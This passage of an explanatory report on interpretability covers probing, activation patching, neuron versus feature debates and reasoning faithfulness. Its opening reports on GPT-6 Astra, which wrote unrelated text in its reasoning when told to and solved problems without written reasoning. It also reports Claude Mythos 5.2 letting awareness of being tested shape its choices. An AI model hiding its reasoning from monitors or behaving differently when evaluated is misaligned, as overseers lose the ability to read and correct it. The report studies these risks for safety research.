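OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured how well the model could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and how well it could solve problems without writing any reasoning. Either ability could make written reasoning less informative. For the second, the institute estimated how long a competition maths problem could be, in minutes, before the model's success rate without written reasoning fell to half.

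| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

An older model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored only 1.7 per cent on the first measure. In one of OpenAI's examples, the experimenters asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. A reader could not learn from that text how Astra arrived at the answer.

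The UK institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. It did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although phrases with no clear meaning had become more common.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the worrying results come from tests in which the experimenters told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for one task inside ordinary text about another, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, though the range of such tasks is growing if the 30.9-minute figure is even roughly right.

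Astra's design caused further concern. It is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, and so can do more computation between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control went together with the ability to act without writing any reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because they expected other companies to extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might.

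The published evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2 is less direct. Anthropic's system card reports how often the model internally treated an audit as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique, includes the figures. An investigator with white-box tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

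These numbers suggest that one particular reason is influencing Claude's behaviour more often. But they don't include how often the model also wrote that reason down, so they can't show that its written reasoning has become less faithful. The judge might also read too much into the readouts. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did.

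### Whether a model can notice its own internal states

A model can give faithful reports only if information about its internal states reaches the computation that produces the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested this by planting a state and asking the model about it. To get a vector for "text in capitals", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a passage in capital letters and subtracted its activations on the same passage in ordinary type. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its residual stream and asked whether it noticed anything.

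Adding a vector for "bread" to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread", whether or not it can detect the change. Once it has written the word, it could infer from its own text that bread was the injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent.

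When Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not start answering yes, which suggests that the injection had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. The model may still detect only that its activations are abnormal, and then name whatever concept the injection has made most likely. This would be a kind of self-monitoring, but a much cruder one than identifying why it recommended Paris. The model also failed in about four trials out of five, and some of what it said about its experience in the successful ones may have been made up.

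In another experiment, closer to the question of reasons, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But the result also shows that a model can sincerely, so to speak, claim an intention that an experimenter planted.

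### Training a model to explain itself

If models are unreliable at reporting their internal states, training might make them more reliable. Li and colleagues used existing white-box methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations, then trained models to give the same explanations. Most of their tests concerned features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's vector into the input as though it were a word, and the model had to describe the kind of text that activates the feature, such as "city names".

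They also wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model explains it. They trained several models to describe the same Llama features and tested them on features held out from training. An AI judge scored how well each description matched the reference label, out of 100:

| Model giving the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 |
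| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different family | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the small model's | 74.1 |
| No training, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

The small Llama explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access to its own internals. But closely related models did just as well, and most of the large Llama's disadvantage disappeared once the experimenters trained a conversion to align the two models' activations. The benefit seems to come from having similar internals, so that the vectors mean much the same thing in both models, rather than from being the same model. The differences were larger on raw activations, which the models had not seen in training. There, on a different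 measure, the small Llama scored 49.7, the aligned large Llama 33.8 and Qwen 21.1.

The reference labels are a further weakness, since an automated method produced them and a model trained on them could learn that method's mistakes. The experimenters also tested the descriptions by having a separate model use each one to predict where the feature would be active. The trained Llama's descriptions scored 45.1 on this test and the reference labels scored 43.3, so Llama had not merely learned to produce worse versions of the labels.

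Describing what a feature responds to falls well short of explaining why the model gave an answer. Two other tasks in the study come closer, and the model explaining itself had an advantage in these too. In one, it predicts how replacing an activation would change its output. In the other, it predicts the effect of deleting part of the prompt, such as a hint. A model that could do the second task reliably could report that the professor's remark had changed its answer, which the models in the hint experiments usually failed to do.

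## Explaining an output by its internal mechanism

We can check a model's account of its reasons only if we have an independent account of what it did. A mechanistic explanation is meant to provide one by identifying the internal parts that produced an output and how each part affected the next, from the prompt to the scores for the next token.

The circuit sketched earlier for "The capital of France is" would be a mechanistic explanation if the model worked that way. The behavioural explanation, that the model answered "Paris" because the prompt named France, would apply equally well to looking up the answer in a printed table of capitals.

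### Four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, which takes in some tokens and returns a probability for each possible next one. People use a larger system, which includes a program that samples the tokens and perhaps a search tool or a second model. An explanation based on reading the chain of thought isn't model-level, because the whole system produces that text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't dismiss such explanations. They say the field's focus on networks is partly a historical accident, and that studying single networks may not explain what a group of interacting models does.

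An ontic explanation mentions only things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. This condition is harder to apply to a language model, since nobody can directly see whether it contains a "France" feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the results of interventions, it would be close to a miracle for its parts to correspond to nothing real. The argument is weaker if a rival mechanism makes the same predictions.

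A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. Several familiar kinds of explanation fail here:

- Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks. This is only a correlation, and hot weather may produce both.
- The heart exists to pump blood. This gives the heart's purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.
- A metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated. This cites a general law. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

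"The model wrote 'Paris' because its developers trained it to be accurate" fails in the same way as the explanation of the heart.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. "The model answered 'Paris' because it understands geography" is hardly falsifiable, because a wrong answer could always mean that it understands geography imperfectly. The claim that one particular attention head carries information about the country to the last position is falsifiable. If a researcher replaces that head's output and the answer never changes, the result is evidence against the claim.

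Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The schoolbook method of adding 36 and 59 gives the same answer as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is behaviourally faithful for that sum. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because the model adds by different steps.

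Not everyone who calls their work mechanistic would accept these conditions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the model |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic, which grew out of AI safety |
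| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI models |

A probe that finds the country in a model's activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because it shows only a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is close to the narrow sense. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlighted the most important pixels in an image. Since the label can now describe who did the work as well as how they did it, readers have to check which kind of claim a "mechanistic" paper makes.

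### Induction heads

Attention heads that continue repeated patterns show why a label for what a part does is not yet a mechanism. Given "Dr Okafor met Dr", a language model is likely to continue with "Okafor". (We can suppose that each word is one token.) Anthropic researchers described a mechanism for this in 2021:

1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at "Okafor" now contains the information that the previous token was "Dr".
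2. In a later layer, another head, the induction head, works at the second "Dr". It gives most of its weight to positions whose previous token was "Dr", and so to "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies "Okafor" into the current stream, which raises that word's score.

Later studies identified induction heads with a simpler test. Researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that it can predict the second half only by using the first, and measure whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and whether it raises that token's score. This test defines induction heads by their behaviour, even though they are inside the model, because it doesn't matter how a head finds the right position.

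The heads that pass this test are not exactly the heads that work by the three steps. Many that pass also do other things on ordinary text, even in very small models. In a four-layer model completing the documentation of Python programs, one head acted both as an induction head and, roughly, as a head of the type in step 1.

Knowing the mechanism lets us make predictions that we couldn't make from the label, which tells us only that the head passed the test. For example, if a head works by the three steps, disabling the early head that supplies its information should stop it from finding "Okafor". But the label is safer when the mechanism is poorly understood. People could identify fire even when they wrongly believed it was the escape of a substance called phlogiston.

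Some researchers reserve "mechanistic" for an account of the whole causal path from input to output, and by that standard even the three steps are incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would be only one component of such an account. The account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. Most early work in the field would not meet this standard.

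### How researchers look for a mechanism

The researcher first chooses the units for describing the computation, such as attention heads, neurons or the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers now seriously disagree about which units to use.

The next task is to work out what each part represents, which takes more than collecting texts that activate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For an activation to represent France, it must carry information about whether the text is about France, so that a probe could detect that information. The model must also use the information, so that removing it makes the model worse at questions about France. Finally, the activation must be able to misrepresent. If a researcher transplants it into a prompt about China, the model should become more likely to treat the prompt as if it were about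 France.

The researcher then traces how the parts affect each other. One method is to calculate the connections directly from the weights, but this can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two features can have a strong connection in the weights but never be active in the same text. The connection may be a side effect of fitting many features into a limited space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

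The last step is to intervene, for example by activation patching. To measure how far a patch moves the output, let m be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Beijing". Then:

share of the effect = (m for the original run − m for the patched run) ÷ (m for the original run − m for the source run)

The original run uses the France prompt, and the source run uses the same prompt with "China" in place of "France". The patched run uses the France prompt with one activation taken from the source run. A share of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and a share of 100 per cent means that it moved the scores all the way to those of the China prompt. With some invented scores:

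| Run | Paris | Beijing | m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0% |
| China prompt | 2 | 8 | −6 | 100% |
| France prompt, head A's output from the China prompt | 4 | 7 | −3 | 75% |
| France prompt, head B's output from the China prompt | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5% |

For head A, the calculation is (6 − (−3)) ÷ (6 − (−6)) = 9 ÷ 12. This head's output carries much of what makes the model prefer one capital to the other, while head B's carries little. Scores are more useful here than probabilities, because head B's effect would be easy to miss in the probabilities. If "Paris" and "Beijing" were the only possible tokens, patching head B would lower the probability of "Paris" only from 99.75 to 99.55 per cent.

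The shares for different parts need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose two other heads both carry the country to the last position, and either one alone is nearly enough. Patching each separately might give a share of 10 per cent, while patching both together gives 80. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. The investor-email experiment had the same difficulty, since removing one reason for the warning left the others in place.

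A large share also doesn't show what information the activation carried. France and China differ in their capitals, languages and continents, and head A might carry any of these. Repeating the test with France and Italy, which share a continent, would show whether the result depended on the difference in continent.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's work on rhymed verse uses these methods to study how Claude arrives at a rhyme, which a reader cannot see from the output. The experimenters gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could have written this same line either by going word by word and finding a rhyme when it reached the end, or by settling on "rabbit" first and writing a line that led up to it.

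In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in a couplet. At the end of the first line, the model already represented possible rhymes for the second, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", although this does not rhyme with the first line.

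The couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier was a repetition of this work. For it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description and a description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The experimenters edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one. This gave a vector, Δ, pointing from the rabbit plan towards the mouse plan. They added it to the residual stream at the line break only:

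new stream = old stream + α × (length of old stream) × Δ ÷ (length of Δ)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the stream. Once the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the need for a rhyme can't explain these endings. The experimenters changed nothing after the line break, so the model must have carried the effect of the edit forward over several words. This is good evidence that the model's state at the line break influences how the line ends, but weaker evidence that it plans the last word. The edit might have made mice more likely to appear anywhere in the line. One of the odd results, "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", fits this possibility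 rather well, because both new words appear before the end.

The steering failed about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they edited, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the tools in their study recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

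These suggestions could be tested separately. If the layer was wrong, the same edit should work better at another layer. If the plan is spread out, editing several positions together should help. If the reconstruction is at fault, a vector taken directly from couplets that end in "mouse" should outperform one made from a description. Until someone runs these tests, we don't know whether the failures come from a flawed edit or from a part of the mechanism the experimenters haven't found. The experiment on Opus 4.6 also doesn't explain how the model chose "rabbit" over "habit", or how the choice shaped the words in between.

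### Neurons or learned features

The experiments on Haiku used learned features because many researchers had concluded that neurons were too hard to interpret. Individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity, and researchers usually attributed it to superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small model and argued that the autoencoder's features were a better unit of analysis than the model's neurons. They scored the neurons for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of a possible 14.

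In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image model that supplied many of the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger model had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, we would expect a small network to combine unrelated things.

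Cammarata re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature in superposition to be recovered later, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many of the odd cases seem to be natural extensions of a single function. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

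If Cammarata is right, researchers who study learned features are studying an approximation of the network when they could study the network itself. But the 90 per cent figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

Goodfire followed this with more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward sub-networks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron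 from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easy test of the neuron's description. The description "Colorado" will separate a passage about Denver from most other passages, but it may not reveal which passages about Colorado activate the neuron. In a harder test, experimenters used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, then disabled the neuron and substituted the simulated values. For strong activations, which affect the model most, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.

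In November 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported further evidence for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so inputs that look unrelated may have a common effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John".

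In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a much better result for neurons than the older work suggests, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher might therefore be able to read how the model recalls a fact, even though no single neuron stores it.

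#### What the neuron results leave open

A network can be too large to understand even if most of its parts are easy to label. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in their prediction error to at most 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

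The same study found that Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent leaves out an expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. These results show that an explanation listing every neuron in use would be far too long for a person to follow. Neither result means that individual neurons are hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

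For a narrow task, the relevant set may be much smaller. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. This removes one of the main practical arguments for learned features, that they would need fewer active parts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so the case for learned features does not depend entirely on superposition. For example, a network with two neurons could store one concept as the activations (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the network can store both concepts without interference. Yet each neuron responds to both concepts, and only the directions separate them. Evidence against superposition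 is therefore not enough to show that neurons are the right parts. That requires direct evidence about what the neurons do, which Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have begun to collect.

The right parts may also differ from place to place within a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information has to be compressed more, but not in the feed-forward neurons, because using superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If so, a researcher could read the feed-forward blocks neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions to read what passes between them.

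Another compromise is to build features out of neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that collects a model's neuron activations over a large body of text, finds small groups of neurons that tend to activate together, and treats each group as one feature. Unlike the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, these are directly tied to the model's neurons.

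Neither side has consistently done better in practical tests so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. In detection, the neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training, which makes them a sensible place to start.

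## When several mechanisms fit the evidence

A proposed mechanism can pass its tests and still be wrong, whether it is made up of neurons or learned features. It may involve information that the model contains but doesn't use. Another mechanism may pass the same tests, or the method may also find equally convincing mechanisms in networks with random weights.

### Information the model holds but doesn't use

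A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations. A model causally uses the property if changing the part of the activations that carries it would change the output.

Suppose a tiny model keeps just two numbers about each prompt. One of them, x₁, is 1 if the prompt names France and −1 if it names China. The other, x₂, is 1 if the prompt ends in a question mark and −1 if it doesn't. The model then calculates:

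score for "Paris" − score for "Beijing" = 6x₁ + 0x₂

A probe that reads x₂ will detect question marks with 100 per cent accuracy, but changing x₂ never changes the answer. We can see this from the formula here. In a real language model, later layers might use an activation in many different ways, so researchers have to intervene on it to find out whether it affects the output.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment that looked for a direction in each of three models' activations that predicted capitulation, meaning that the model gives up its answer, and then removed it. In Qwen-1.5B, the direction scored 0.632 as a predictor, comfortably better than chance, but removing it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778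 in a third reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Better probes may be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, though three models are too few to show how good a probe has to be. Qwen-1.5B may also still use the information, because a weak probe may have found only a rough approximation of the direction the model uses.

A more accurate probe can show the same gap. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a study by Sudheendra and Srivastava of whether models represent the logical validity of an argument. The probe decoded validity almost perfectly, even where the model's own answers were close to chance. Intervening along the probe's direction had only weak effects, similar to those of random directions.

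Even when a model does use the direction that a probe has found, the probe can mislead researchers about which features matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They examined an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the model was using at least some of what the probe detects. They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the probe's reading among learned features:

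probe reading ≈ sum over all features of (feature's activation × its alignment with the probe)

A feature's alignment measures how closely its direction matches the probe's. Its contribution is its alignment multiplied by its activation, so a closely aligned feature can still contribute little if it is barely active. In a hypothetical example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5.

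Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by alignment, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each one. Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same in both rankings, and only 22 of the top 200. They then removed sets of 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
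| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Those the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers. So a researcher can't judge an edit's effect on the model by its effect on the probe. The edits also didn't make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent. These results come from one layer of one model. The top row shows that researchers can still use a probe to find the features that matter if they also consider how active each feature is.

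When an intervention has no effect, the intervention itself may be at fault. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that steering models along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while patching in the whole activation from another sentence did have an effect, which depended on the layer. With steering alone, the experimenters could have wrongly concluded that the models did not use the information stored in those activations.

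### Tests that many explanations pass

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. For example, if a shop's receipts show only the total price of a pen and a pencil, we can't work out the price of the pen, however many receipts we have. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic explanations are enough to identify just one.

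They trained networks small enough for them to check the possible explanations exhaustively, or nearly so. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, and the table shows the intermediate values for two of them:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
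|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either of these is 1. The algorithms always give the same output, but they reach it through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first algorithm and both 0 in the second.

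#### Starting from a circuit

One common strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations, and often found more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 0.7. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

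#### Starting from an algorithm

The opposite strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for the parts of the network that carry it out. Researchers often test the match with an interchange intervention. The test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. To test the algorithm that uses "A or B" and "A and B", a researcher would:

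1. Choose some neurons that might represent "A and B".
2. Run the network with both inputs set to 1. The algorithm's intermediate values are both 1, so its output is 0.
3. Run the network again with A = 1 and B = 0, where "A and B" is 0, and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Repeat the run from step 2, but insert the saved activations. In the algorithm, "A or B" is still 1 but "A and B" is now 0, so the network should output 1.

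Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, because the algorithm must also predict what the network does after an internal change.

If each neuron performs a simple logical operation, a network of this depth could implement any of 56 formulas for XOR. Méloux and colleagues tested only the two in the table. They found 159 ways to match these formulas to parts of the network with 100 per cent interchange accuracy, and each formula had at least one such match.

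#### Larger networks and harder tasks

The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

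Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the reduction levelled off after four gates. Language models learn far more than a few gates, so their training may rule out more explanations. But they are also vastly larger, and nobody can list all their possible circuits. In a network bigger than the logic-gate one, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They admit that this problem may disappear in language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it does has to explain why.

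#### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique. An engineer who wants to correct a model's arithmetic needs an account that predicts the errors and suggests a change that works, and it may not matter if another account would do equally well. Uniqueness matters more when the dispute is about the model's reasons. If one account attributes the model's recommendation of Paris to the train connections and another attributes it to the order of the options, we can't accept both as complete explanations.

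Choosing the simplest explanation still left several candidates in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different mechanism. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover the whole network and justify everything it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. They also accept that it may be impossible to find a unique explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

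Researchers can also report all the explanations that pass their tests, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. If an attention head appears in all of them, researchers can be fairly confident that it matters, even if the rest of the mechanism remains unsettled.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also change a model's output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Pushing a parked car moves it, but doesn't show what makes the car move when someone drives it.

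*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines features that seem to make a model decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. In earlier experiments, researchers had steered models by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which pushed the activations far outside their natural range. If such a vector is at right angles to the stream, the sum is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, times the normal length. An edit this large can affect any later computation that is sensitive to the vector's direction, including computations that the feature never influences on ordinary prompts.

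The effects were smaller in a gentler test, in which the experimenters replaced the feature's value with its value on a matching prompt. Adding a feature and removing it also gave different results. In a Llama model, adding one direction was almost enough to make the model refuse, but removing it at the word in question barely reduced refusals of this kind. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern.

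Researchers who produce a behaviour by adding a feature must therefore still check whether the behaviour depends on it. The obvious test is to remove the feature, but another part of the network may compensate, as with the two heads that each carried the country's name.

### Finding structure in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the task. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, testing 1,000 unrelated places would produce about 50 false positives.

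*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem. In one demonstration, the experimenters gave an older language model, BERT, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations were correlated with whether the review was positive. The experimenters deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests that would have removed these correlations. But a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to come from negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

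The recommended control is to repeat the whole analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

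At every layer, probes for sentiment on the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but they were statistically indistinguishable from probes on 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed this control only in the middle layers. BERT may still have information about sentiment, but the accuracy of these probes is not evidence that BERT learned it.

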